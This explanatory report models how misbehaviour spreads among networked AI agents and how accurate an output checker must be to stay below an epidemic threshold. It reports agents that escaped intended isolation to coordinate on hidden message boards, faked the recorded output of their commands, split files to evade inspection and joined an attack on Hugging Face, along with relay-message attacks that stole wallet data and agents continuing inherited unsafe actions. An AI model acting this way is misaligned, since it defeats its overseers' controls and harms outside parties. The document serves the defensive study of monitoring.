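# Threshold effects for imperfect output checking in networks of AI agents

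## How does misbehaviour pass between AI agents, and what does a checker do?

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps with little human input. Agents increasingly read what other agents write, so a bad instruction, a false claim or a forbidden shortcut can pass from one to the next. In one case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another on an unauthorised message board, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices on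 behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

Agents had been leaving each other messages since before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first such message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note in a shared store of software packages asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. In the July tests, agents had a strong reason to look for help, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Three hours after the first message on the main July message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved set. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the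 incident mainly as a security issue, and later attributed it to models resorting, when tasks were hard, to strategies their developers did not intend.

No program inspected those messages before other agents read them. A program that does this is called a checker, and it is often a language model itself. Checkers miss some misbehaviour, so we need to know how much they can miss before it spreads anyway. Epidemiologists have studied a very similar question about vaccines, and their mathematics applies reasonably well to agents, given some assumptions that need checking.

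### Agents and the arrows between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus the software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or command line, observes the result, and repeats. The model's context is everything it has as input at a given moment, including its instructions, its own earlier reasoning, tool results and anything other agents have sent. Memory is what the agent stores outside the context and can load later, such as a file of notes.

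A message from another agent sits alongside the receiving agent's own instructions and work, mostly in the same form, as text. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) don't change. For this reason, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the session, not the model, as what becomes infected. One copy of a model can misbehave in one session while another copy works normally in another, and resetting the first session can return it to normal. A reset helps less if the misbehaviour has already reached a memory file or a shared folder, because the next session may read it there.

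A diagram of a communication network has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each writer to each of its readers. The direction matters because an agent that only reads can pick up a misbehaviour but cannot pass it on. A hop is one passage along an arrow. On a message board, an arrow runs from each agent that posts to every agent that reads the post, so the diagram is very dense.

Some of the arrows may be unintended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running public agent tests, looking for routes between sessions that were supposed to be separate. In one, each agent worked inside its own container, a sealed-off compartment on a shared machine, but the default settings put all the containers on a common network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used another to read three freshly made test strings from it exactly. Switching off the receiver's network access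 closed the route. The researchers had given the receiver the address, so the test shows that the route existed but not whether an agent would have found it alone, though the July incident suggests that some would.

### What spreads, and what counts as spreading

The simplest thing that can spread between agents is a message that includes an instruction to forward it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on an internal platform where over 100 agents, each acting for a human, posted on forums and messaged one another. In one attack, the researchers sent a single agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. The message reached all six agents in the test group, then returned to the first and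 kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take.

A false claim spreads differently, because agents repeat it without being asked. On the same platform, an attacker manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to upvote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up supporting details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions.

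Prohibited ways of doing a task also spread, because they work or look as if they might. On the July board, an agent posted a method, with code, for faking the recorded output of its own commands. Several agents reproduced it and some improved on it. Wijk and colleagues found clear traces of such faking in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed.

These differences affect what a checker can detect. The relay message had to carry its own instructions at every hop, so a checker had a fairly stable text to look for. The smear picked up new wording and new invented evidence as it spread. The faking method could travel as a file, and agents on the July board split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, usually after compressing it. A checker that read those entries one at a time would have seen gibberish.

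In all of these cases an agent can read the harmful message and do nothing with it. Reading it is exposure, and acting on it or passing it on is adoption. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board while the attack on Hugging Face was under way, and over 90% of them quickly joined. One agent that was exposed but did not adopt wrote in its reasoning that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. An affected agent is one that has adopted a misbehaviour and can pass it on. The transmission probability, p, is the chance that one unchecked contact with an affected agent's output makes the reader affected. It varies widely between models and kinds of message.

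Starting a misbehaviour is also different from copying one. The first agent to misbehave in a chain is the seed, whether an attacker set it off or it went wrong by itself. Seeds and copies can be hard to tell apart afterwards, as a harmless invention on the July board shows. One agent set up a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came later, when an agent inspected another's inbox and made its own on the same pattern. Anyone who only counted mailboxes would have taken the second one for a copy. It is also unclear how much of the attack itself spread by copying, since nearly all the agents ran one model on similar tasks and some may have needed little persuading.

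Making seeds rare helps less than one might expect in a large population. If each decision has a chance q of going wrong unprompted, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one seed in M decisions is 1 − (1 − q)^M. For a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one seed in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each making many decisions. Wu and colleagues add that an agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still readily follow one when it receives it as another agent's half-finished work, and their experiments support this. So it makes sense to assume that seeds will occur and to ask what happens next.

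### What a checker changes

A checker's catch rate, s, is the share of harmful messages it stops, so its miss rate is 1 − s. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless messages it stops. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that blocked every message would have a perfect catch rate but would prevent the agents from working.

OpenAI's coding product, Codex, already has something close to a checker. In a mode called auto-review, a second model reviews any action that needs special permissions before the agent carries it out, and either blocks the action or asks the user. Auto-review inspects actions rather than messages, unlike the checkers discussed here, but it can make the same two kinds of error. It was not running in the July tests. When OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Whether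 flagging most of them is enough depends on how fast the misbehaviour spreads without a checker.

The measure for that is the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects early on, while nearly everyone else is still unaffected. Without checking it is written R0. Suppose, as a calculation, that an affected agent's output goes to five readers and that p = 0.4. Then

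R0 = 5 × 0.4 = 2.

On average, the seed affects two agents, those two affect four, and the tenth hop adds about 1,000 more. The five readers are all those the agent reaches while it stays affected, so shutting it down early also lowers R0.

Now put a checker on every arrow. A harmful message has to get past the checker before it can affect anyone, so the reproduction number with checking is

R = R0 × (1 − s).

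If the checker catches 30% of harmful messages, R is 1.4. The misbehaviour spreads more slowly than it would without a checker, but it still grows, and the tenth hop adds about 29 agents on average. If the checker catches 60%, R is 0.8, so each hop affects fewer agents on average than the one before, and the tenth adds about 0.1. Doubling the catch rate therefore cuts the tenth-hop average by far more than half. The epidemic threshold, R = 1, lies between these two cases. Spread dies out below the threshold. Above it, spread can grow to cover a large part of the network, though it can also stop early. Even with no checker and R0 = 2, there is about an 8% chance (0.6 multiplied by itself five times) that none of the seed's five readers adopts the misbehaviour. The false-alarm rate does not affect R, but it determines how many harmless messages the checker wrongly flags in exchange for this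 protection.

This checker resembles what epidemiologists call a leaky vaccine, which lowers the chance of infection at each exposure without making anyone immune. The overall risk still grows with repeated exposure. If a checker catches 90% of harmful messages, and its chance of missing each one is independent of the others, a reader who is sent ten has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one.

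### What the simple theory assumes

That last condition is one of four that the simple theory assumes: the checker's misses are independent of one another, a single contact is enough to affect a reader, there are many agents, and the network stays fixed while the misbehaviour spreads. None of these is quite true of AI agents, and some are less accurate than others.

The assumption that misses are independent is probably the most doubtful. If a message got past a checker because of its wording, an exact copy will most likely get past the same checker at the next hop, so the catch rate measured over all messages is a poor guide to whether the copy will be caught. Misses on a message board can also be linked without any copying. If the checker looks at a post only once, when it goes up, one miss exposes every reader of the post.

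Whether one contact is enough seems to depend on what is spreading. It was enough for the relay message. The smear gained credibility as more agents joined in, so it was more believable to a reader who saw fifty comments than to a reader who saw one. Shared conventions fit the one-contact picture even less well. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated thousands of agents, with behaviour taken from four language models, playing a game in which pairs try to settle on the same word. Once a population had agreed on a word, it typically switched to a rival only if a large enough share of agents always used the rival, so a lone dissenter would not usually start a spread the way a single infection can start an epidemic.

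The formula for R needs the assumption of many agents because it ignores that a misbehaviour can run out of new agents to affect, as happened after six hops in Microsoft's test group. Wu and colleagues note that limited numbers, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can all shift the threshold, and they treat R0 as something to estimate for each system in use. The approximation is much safer with tens of thousands of agents, at least early on.

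The network in July was not fixed but changed by the hour. OpenAI launched new sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which found the message board and joined it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Agents also created new connections, and a checker on the old connections does not see what passes along the new ones. OpenAI took the original package store offline on 5 July and replaced it with a clean one, which wiped the messages agents had left there. By 8 July the agents had worked out how to write messages in folder names, and had a new board.

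## How accurate must a checker be when all agents have similar numbers of contacts?

If every agent has about the same number of readers, the accuracy a checker needs depends only on R0. With a checker on every message, R is (1 − s)R0, and the threshold is at R = 1. Setting (1 − s)R0 equal to 1 and solving for s gives the required catch rate:

s = 1 − 1/R0.

Under this formula, if an affected agent would affect ten others without a checker, the checker can miss at most one harmful message in ten, because the threshold allows only one new case for each existing one. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population that must be immune for a disease to die out. The table gives calculated values.

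| R0 | Required catch rate | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% |

A mediocre checker is enough when R0 is low. At the bottom of the table, the 98% checker has to miss only a fifth as many messages as the 90% checker. A message board could produce even an R0 of 50 if 500 agents read each post and a tenth of them adopted what they read.

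Because R is a product, anything that lowers R0 reduces the accuracy the checker needs. Halving either the number of readers or the chance that an agent adopts what it reads doubles the miss rate the system can tolerate. The formula applies only when contacts are fairly even, because a few agents with very many readers raise the required accuracy.

### Where the idea comes from

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this mathematics to computer viruses, which then spread mostly on floppy disks, in a 1991 paper, *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes the models the group had built by then. In these models, a machine is either infected or clean. Each day, an infected machine has some chance of passing the virus to another machine (the virus's birth rate) and some chance that somebody finds and removes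 the infection (the death rate). A cleaned machine can catch the virus again.

If the birth rate is higher than the death rate, the virus can spread widely, although it may die out early by chance. If the birth rate is lower, the virus may reach a few machines but then disappears. An imperfect defence can therefore work without blocking every infection or finding every infected machine at once, as long as infections end faster than new ones begin.

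White and colleagues illustrate both sides of the threshold with simulations of 100 machines. When the birth rate was five times the death rate, infections rose and then levelled off. When it was 10% below the death rate, the virus caused only very small outbreaks before dying out.

R0 is the ratio of birth rate to death rate, so it was 5 in the first simulation and 0.9 in the second. A filter that blocked a share s of infectious contacts would multiply the birth rate by 1 − s, so at R0 = 5 it would need to block 80% of them to bring R0 down to 1. The calculated share of machines infected once an unfiltered virus levelled off is also roughly 80%. At that point, each infected machine infects just one clean machine before somebody cleans it, so four in five of its infectious contacts must be with machines that already have the virus. The filter blocks the same share of contacts from the start,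 while the machines are still clean.

The defences of the time blocked some infections and found and removed others, whereas the checkers considered here only block them. Blocking and removal both lower R.

### Below the threshold

A seed can still do damage when R is below 1. On average it affects R agents directly, those affect R² more, and so on, so the total including the seed is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

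The average outbreak reaches 2 agents at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, so a checker that barely meets the required catch rate allows quite large outbreaks. Holding the average to two agents means halving the tolerable miss rate. At R0 = 10, for example, the checker would have to catch 95% of harmful messages instead of 90%.

Outbreak sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of agents each affected agent goes on to affect follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual when many readers each have a small chance of adopting. By calculation, at R = 0.9 about 41% of seeds affect no other agents. About 2% of seeds lead to outbreaks of more than 100 agents, and these outbreaks account for about a third of all affected agents. Someone who watches only twenty or thirty outbreaks could easily miss the big ones and would then underestimate the average.

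Records of real computer viruses show a similar pattern. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), studied a large population of office PCs whose users reported every virus to a central desk. They defined an incident as one arrival of a virus from outside plus all the infections that followed from it. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs while the organisations were first introducing anti-virus software, user training and central reporting, and 1.6 PCs in 1991, after these measures had been in place for some time. Very large incidents were rare throughout, so Kephart and White concluded that this population was below the epidemic threshold, even though some of the same viruses were holding steady or spreading elsewhere. They attribute most of the drop in incident size to the measures, which seems plausible, but other things may also have changed between the two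 periods.

In the earlier period, only 12% of incidents involved more than five PCs, but they accounted for 59% of all infected PCs. If we treat 3.4 as the average outbreak size 1/(1 − R), then R was about 0.71. With that value, the Poisson calculation gives 15% and 55%, which is surprisingly close. The fit is worse for 1991, when the average of 1.6 corresponds to an R of about 0.38. The calculation then gives 2% of incidents and 9% of infected PCs, while the real figures were 2.5% and 19%. An exact match was unlikely because Kephart and White recorded an incident of size zero whenever someone caught a virus before it infected any PC, and the theory has no outbreaks of size zero.

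Being below the threshold kept each incident small but did not make incidents rare. In the last quarter of 1991, about one PC in a thousand caught a virus from outside, and the rate was rising. Three years later, White and colleagues still put the rate at well-prepared organisations at about one incident per thousand PCs each quarter.

The same would be true of agents, because checking messages limits the spread from a seed but doesn't prevent the seed itself. If a company's agents produce 20 seeds a day, about 200 agents would be affected each day at R = 0.9, about 40 at R = 0.5, and 20 with a perfect checker.

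### Above the threshold

When R is above 1, many seeds still come to nothing. A seed may happen to affect no one, or it may affect two agents that both happen to affect no one. The spread dies out if every chain that the seed starts dies out. Write π for the chance that a seed takes off, meaning that its spread would continue indefinitely if there were always new agents to affect. If the numbers are Poisson, the seed starts on average Rπ chains that take off themselves, and the chance that it starts none is e^(−Rπ). So

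π = 1 − e^(−Rπ).

Solving this numerically gives a take-off chance of about 31% at R = 1.2, 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2.

If seeds keep arriving, one will probably take off eventually, even if the first few die out. At R = 1.2, the chance that at least one of ten independent seeds takes off is about 98%. Chance extinction also makes small tests misleading. If a developer plants a harmful message among its agents three times at R = 1.2, all three attempts will die out about a third of the time. That result would therefore tell the developer little about which side of the threshold the system is on.

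The chance of take-off also depends on how unevenly agents spread the misbehaviour. In the IBM models, an affected agent has the same chance of being shut down at every moment, so some stop almost immediately and others continue for a long time. Even if the average R is the same as before, fewer agents do most of the spreading, so more chains break early. The chance of take-off is then 1 − 1/R, which is only 17% at R = 1.2 and 33% at R = 1.5.

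The required catch rate doesn't change when agents are more alike than the Poisson distribution assumes, because the threshold is still at R = 1. Take-off does become more likely, however. When every affected agent has exactly five readers and each reader adopts with probability 0.4, R is 2 and the take-off chance is about 89%, compared with 80% in the Poisson case.

### Where extra accuracy helps most

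Improving a checker by a given amount helps far more near the threshold than away from it, as the table below shows for a network of 10,000 agents with R0 = 4. The figures are calculated assuming that numbers of contacts follow a Poisson distribution, that readers are scattered at random through the network, and that each agent becomes affected at most once.

| Catch rate | R | Average number of agents affected per seed |
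|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | about 6,300 |
| 60% | 1.6 | about 4,100 |
| 70% | 1.2 | about 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% cuts the damage about 200-fold. Going from 60% to 70% cuts it by roughly three quarters, and going from 80% to 90% cuts it by two thirds. The drop between 70% and 80% is so steep because, above the threshold, higher accuracy reduces both the share of seeds that take off and the share of the network that each of those affects. At R = 1.2, both shares are about 31%, and they fall towards zero as R approaches 1.

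A developer deciding whether to pay for a better checker needs to know roughly what R0 is. A checker that catches 78% of harmful messages gives R = 0.88 if R0 is 4, which is below the threshold, but R = 1.1 if R0 is 5, which is above it. An error of this size is easy to make because R0 depends on how many agents read each message, how readily they adopt what they read and how long an affected agent keeps sending harmful messages.

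R0 can also change while the checker stays the same, as it apparently did for computer viruses in the 1990s. Viruses that infected program files had once caused about half of all incidents. According to White and colleagues, a typical one often stopped Windows from starting, so as Windows became popular, users noticed the infection and removed it. Viruses that infected a disk's start-up area mostly left Windows working, and by the second quarter of 1995 they accounted for nearly 90% of incidents. Better detection can't explain the difference, because even older anti-virus programs could detect all the common viruses of both kinds.

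For agents, the change would more likely raise R0. Updating a model in a way that made it more willing to follow notes from other agents would do this, as would giving more agents access to a message board. A checker that had been accurate enough might then be inadequate, even though its accuracy had not changed.

White and colleagues found that anti-virus software made a significant difference inside well-run organisations but had much less effect on which computer viruses spread worldwide. Presumably many machines elsewhere didn't run it, or didn't run it often. The formula 1 − 1/R0 assumes that every message is checked, and a high catch rate doesn't help with messages that aren't.

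### Small networks blur the threshold

All of this works best for large populations, and many groups of agents are small. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated how a false claim spreads among 32 agents that all have the same number of links. An agent in their model can receive the claim and then either reject it or start repeating it as true. An agent that repeats the claim eventually corrects itself, after a random length of time. The reproduction number is

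R = q × τ × k,

where k is the number of links per agent, τ is the average number of times the claim crosses each link while the sender is repeating it, and q is the chance that a reader who receives the claim goes on to repeat it. Anything that makes readers reject more claims before passing them on lowers q, so it multiplies R in the same way as a checker's miss rate.

One set of simulations fixed τ at 0.12, so adding links increased an agent's total influence. With 16 links and q = 1/3, for example, R is 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64. Each combination of settings had 500 runs, and a run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents came to repeat the claim. The last column of the table is the take-off chance 1 − 1/R, calculated here for comparison.

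| Links per agent (k) | Chance of adopting (q) | R | Runs with an outbreak | 1 − 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 4.6% | none |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1.20 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 16 | 2/3 | 1.28 | 26.6% | 22% |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2.40 | 58.4% | 58% |

The share of runs that produced an outbreak rose gradually across the threshold at R = 1, from about one in twenty at R = 0.64 to one in five at R = 1.20. In a very large network, outbreaks would stay small below the threshold and could reach thousands of agents above it. Among 32 agents, the difference is harder to see, because an outbreak of seven might be an unlucky run below the threshold or the start of real growth above it.

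The table is also a rough test of a checker that catches half of all harmful messages, since adding such a checker has the same effect on R as halving q. With 30 links per agent, halving q cut outbreaks from 58% of runs to 20%, even though R stayed above 1. With 16 links, it cut them from 27% to 5%. A real checker might do slightly worse, because in the simulations an agent that rejects the claim remembers the correction for a while and resists the claim if it hears it again. An agent whose checker silently removes a message gains no such resistance.

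The simple formula 1 − 1/R predicts the simulated outbreak rate well here, partly because two errors happen to offset each other. It leaves out runs that reach seven agents and then die out, which the simulations count as outbreaks, so its estimate should be too low. It also ignores the size of the network, which should make its estimate too high. If there were always new agents to affect, about 30% of seeds would reach seven agents at R = 1.20 and about 9% at R = 0.64, by calculation, compared with roughly 20% and 5% in the simulations. The simulated rates are much lower because, in a group of 32, the claim soon comes back to agents that are already repeating it or have just rejected it.

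Cutting links would lower R without a checker, but Niu and colleagues also show that it can make agents less accurate. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and those of its contacts, and each answer is independently right 65% of the time. An agent then needs at least 16 contacts for the vote to be right 90% of the time. With q = 2/3, an agent with 16 contacts already has R = 1.28, so no network in their model can be both that accurate and below the threshold. A checker could lower R without removing links. By the formula 1 − 1/R0, it would need to catch about 22% of harmful messages with 16 contacts per agent and about 58% with 30.

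For a team of five or ten agents, the threshold isn't a very useful target. An R of 0.9 is below the threshold, but in a large population it would still mean an average outbreak of ten agents, which is at least the size of the whole team. It is more useful to calculate how often a seed would affect any other agent. In a team of six where the seed's output goes to the other five, and each has a 0.4 chance of adopting it, R0 is 2 and the required catch rate is 50%. If the checker's misses are independent, the seed would still affect at least one teammate about 67% of the time at that catch rate, compared with about 18% at a catch rate of 90% and about 10% at 95%.

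## How readily does misbehaviour spread in experiments?

Several groups measured the transmission probability p, or something close to it, in 2026, and their results range from zero to nearly one. R0 also depends on the number of contacts, which is harder to estimate because researchers choose it in most experiments. We therefore have to assume a number of contacts to convert a measured p into a required catch rate. Our calculations below assume ten, except where an experiment set its own number.

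### Spread between agents that forget

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a message could keep spreading among agents that met briefly and had their context wiped after each meeting. Each agent had its own isolated computer and woke up for sessions of ten turns, during which it could exchange messages with one other agent. Only its files lasted into the next session. These included an ordinary memory file, which started empty, and a core instruction file, which described the agent's personality and standing goals. Agents could edit both. The software inserted the core instruction file into the agent's instructions every time it woke up.

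To start a chain, the researchers put a self-spreading message into the first agent's core file and ran a batch of separate conversations between copies of that agent and fresh agents. The message instructed agents to carry out a specific task and pass the instructions on. The tasks ranged from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. A language model then judged from the fresh agents' files which had taken up the message and would probably try to spread it on waking. Those agents became the senders for the next batch. The batch stayed the same size at every hop, so the share of conversations that produced a new affected agent is an estimate of p at that hop.

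| How the sender became affected | Fresh agent became affected | Sender failed to pass it on | Fresh agent declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers set it up | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Through its core instruction file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Through other files only | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The last two rows differ mostly because of how the senders behaved. Agents that had the message only in another file often overlooked or ignored it on waking, and never brought it up. Agents that found it in their core file usually brought it up, and when they did, they succeeded about 71% of the time (a calculated figure).

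If p = 0.55 and an agent has ten conversations before anyone resets it, R0 is 5.5 and a checker would have to catch about 82% of transmissions. Senders affected through the core file accounted for 88% of the later conversations, so the average p over both kinds of sender is closer to 0.50, which lowers the required catch rate to 80%. The success rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant, so a single value of p describes these chains fairly well. Without a checker, the message would keep spreading with only about two conversations per affected agent.

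A contact here is a whole conversation, in which agents often exchanged four or more messages. The 82% is therefore the share of conversations in which the checker has to stop transmission, and the share of individual messages it has to catch could be lower. Typically, the sender first raised the other agent's interest and then sent the full text. If the checker had an independent chance of catching each of those two messages, and catching either one stopped transmission, it would need to catch only about 57% of them. The required share is probably higher, because the opening message can look harmless.

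The results suggest that preventing agents from editing their core instruction files could also lower R0, even without a checker. If every transmission then went through other files, p might fall to about 0.17. With ten contacts, R0 would be 1.7 and the required catch rate would be 41%. The benefit could be smaller if agents found other ways to keep the message.

I would trust the 55% more than the 61% as a guide to R0, because R0 measures spread from agents that caught the misbehaviour from another agent, and the 61% is for an agent the researchers set up to spread it. The difference was small in these chains but larger in a second experiment, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues seeded one member of a six-agent coding team with an ideology. Messages that spread well when the seed could write to all its teammates mostly failed when it could reach them only through one go-between. Counting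 how many agents a seed persuades can therefore overstate how far a misbehaviour will spread.

### A warning, and a less trusting audience

The researchers stopped the spread in the chains completely by adding a few sentences of warning to the fresh agents' core files. They explained that some agents had picked up ideas that spread themselves, and told the fresh agents not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. Some of the warned agents persuaded the sender to remove the message from its own file.

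Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched for messages that could get past the warning, using agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They tried more than 150 messages over 15 rounds of revision, and none spread beyond one hop. In a few cases an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the instructions on. If that held in general, R0 would be close to zero however many contacts agents had, and no checker would be needed for this kind of message.

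The warning probably works so well because these messages needed a clear instruction to pass them on in order to keep spreading, and the warning describes that kind of instruction. The method for faking command output on the July message board needed no such instruction, because other agents copied it for their own use. A warning about self-spreading messages might do little to stop a method that spreads this way.

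Spread also failed in a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. The researchers used the methods that had worked in the chains to search for posts that would spread there, but found none. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When an agent did adopt a message, its own posts repeated it too weakly for other agents to pick it up. The only moderate success came from a hybrid attack in which an ordinary malicious program rewrote the agent's core file, so the agent didn't need to be persuaded to rewrite it.

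Results from the real Moltbook were similar. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 1.4 million posts from before mid-March 2026, removed a large spam campaign, and used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed designed to spread themselves. The most prominent example was a request for agents to post in a particular forum and copy the request into their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in step with one another produced most of the activity. Some other agents complied, but their activity died down soon after the seven accounts stopped.

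One would expect this when R is below 1 and new seeds keep arriving from outside. In one other case, an invented religion called Crustafarianism, activity continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down, although human users may have contributed. The keyword search targeted explicit requests to spread something, so it could have missed a false claim or a useful trick that agents passed on unprompted.

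### Taking over unsafe work

Agents also hand one another half-finished work, which seems to spread misbehaviour much more effectively than a plain request. Wu and colleagues tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace tasks in areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. In each task, the agent could inspect the situation, carry out one forbidden action or resolve the matter safely.

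The researchers produced the unsafe work with a version of Qwen that had weakened safety training. They froze the record after this model had inspected the situation and decided on the forbidden action, just before it acted. They then presented the record to another model as that model's own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue". For comparison, they also gave the second model a normal version of the task and a version in which a user directly asked for the harmful action. A protected log recorded whether the model carried out the action.

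| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The most instructive case is GLM-5.3, which did harm in one task in five when asked directly, but in more than half when the same goal was presented as work in progress. A developer who tested it only with direct requests might have thought it fairly safe.

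These percentages measure adoption at a single handoff, but an outbreak also requires recipients to pass the unsafe work on. The researchers supplied that work and stopped once the recipient had acted or failed to act, so it is unknown whether the recipient would have passed it to another agent. The transmission probability would be lower than the table suggests if recipients often didn't pass it on, or if agents in a real network treated another agent's message with more caution than a record presented as their own earlier work. It could be higher if agents pass on harmful plans without carrying them out.

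If we nevertheless take 40% to 95% as the transmission probability, ten contacts give an R0 of 4 to 9.5 and a required catch rate of 75% to 89%. The sample is small, with one run of each task per condition. GLM-5.3 Flash's 40% is 8 tasks out of 20, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%, so the required catch rate for that model could be anywhere from 54% to 84%.

The assumption of ten contacts may also be wrong for this kind of spread, since an agent often hands its work to just one successor. R0 is then 0.40 to 0.95, which is below the threshold even without a checker. But at 0.95, the average chain would still include 20 affected agents. A checker that caught only half of the bad handoffs would cut that to about two, so even a mediocre checker would be well worth having in this case, although R0 is already below the threshold.

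Wu and colleagues also cut the unsafe record short at various points to find which part caused harm. With GLM-5.3 Flash, harm occurred in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened record ended in a complete, executable action, and in none of the 38 where it ended partway through reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in any of its 60 shortened runs, but did harm in 85% of runs when it received the whole record.

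A checker might therefore prevent a lot of adoption just by removing pending actions from the work that agents hand over, even if it couldn't tell which actions were harmful. But this could also stop agents from completing many tasks safely. DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't complete any of its shortened tasks safely either, and it ran out of time in 22 of them.

### Counting the agents that a seed affects

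Niu and colleagues counted secondary cases directly in a small experiment with grok-4.3, a model from xAI. They connected six copies of the model so that each had two, four or five contacts, and gave them 36 made-up questions, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that supported the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. They then made one agent assert the wrong answer and told its contacts that this report was 80% reliable.

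| Contacts per agent | Contacts that adopted the wrong answer | Share of contacts that adopted | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | none |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 40% |

The number of secondary cases rose in exact proportion to the number of contacts, as the formula for R0 predicts. But the one-third adoption rate, p, is little evidence of how gullible the model is, because the researchers had in effect chosen it. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 80%, and the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following.

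For 12 of the questions, the spread was left to run to its end. With four or five contacts, the wrong answer reached an average of 1.67 of the other five agents and then stopped, even though R0 was above 1, because only two of the six agents could ever adopt it. One of those two was sometimes the seed, which brings the average down from 2 to 1.67. An adoption rate of one third can mean that every agent gives in a third of the time or, as here, that a third of the agents always give in and the rest never do. The early growth is the same in both cases, but repeated exposure persuades more agents only in the first.

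*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2, depending on the model and assuming five contacts per agent. The required catch rate is therefore 50% to 76%.

### Why the rates differ so much

The way researchers chose their messages explains some of the variation. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model write and revise messages, kept the ones that spread best, and counted the search as successful when a message survived five hops. Their 55% is therefore a figure for messages selected to spread, and it is reasonable to plan with if an attacker could run a similar search. A misbehaviour that arises by accident hasn't been selected this way and would probably spread less readily on average, although with enough seeds a few may spread well. The search sometimes failed, and it never produced a message that got Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to leak secrets and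 pass the request on.

Models also differ greatly in susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain experiments. Even when the researchers put the message in the first agent's core file, the agent deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its core file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one. The researchers had developed the messages on Haiku, which may have made other models look more resistant than they are. That probably doesn't fully explain Sonnet's resistance, because a search aimed at Sonnet also failed.

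However, a model's resistance doesn't carry over reliably from one setting to another. In the coding teams, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both rejected a message that called for AI supremacy, but in the chains both passed on instructions to take harmful actions that were presented as useful, such as tidying up a shared computer. In the coding teams, a message about AI welfare spread among every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write it to memory.

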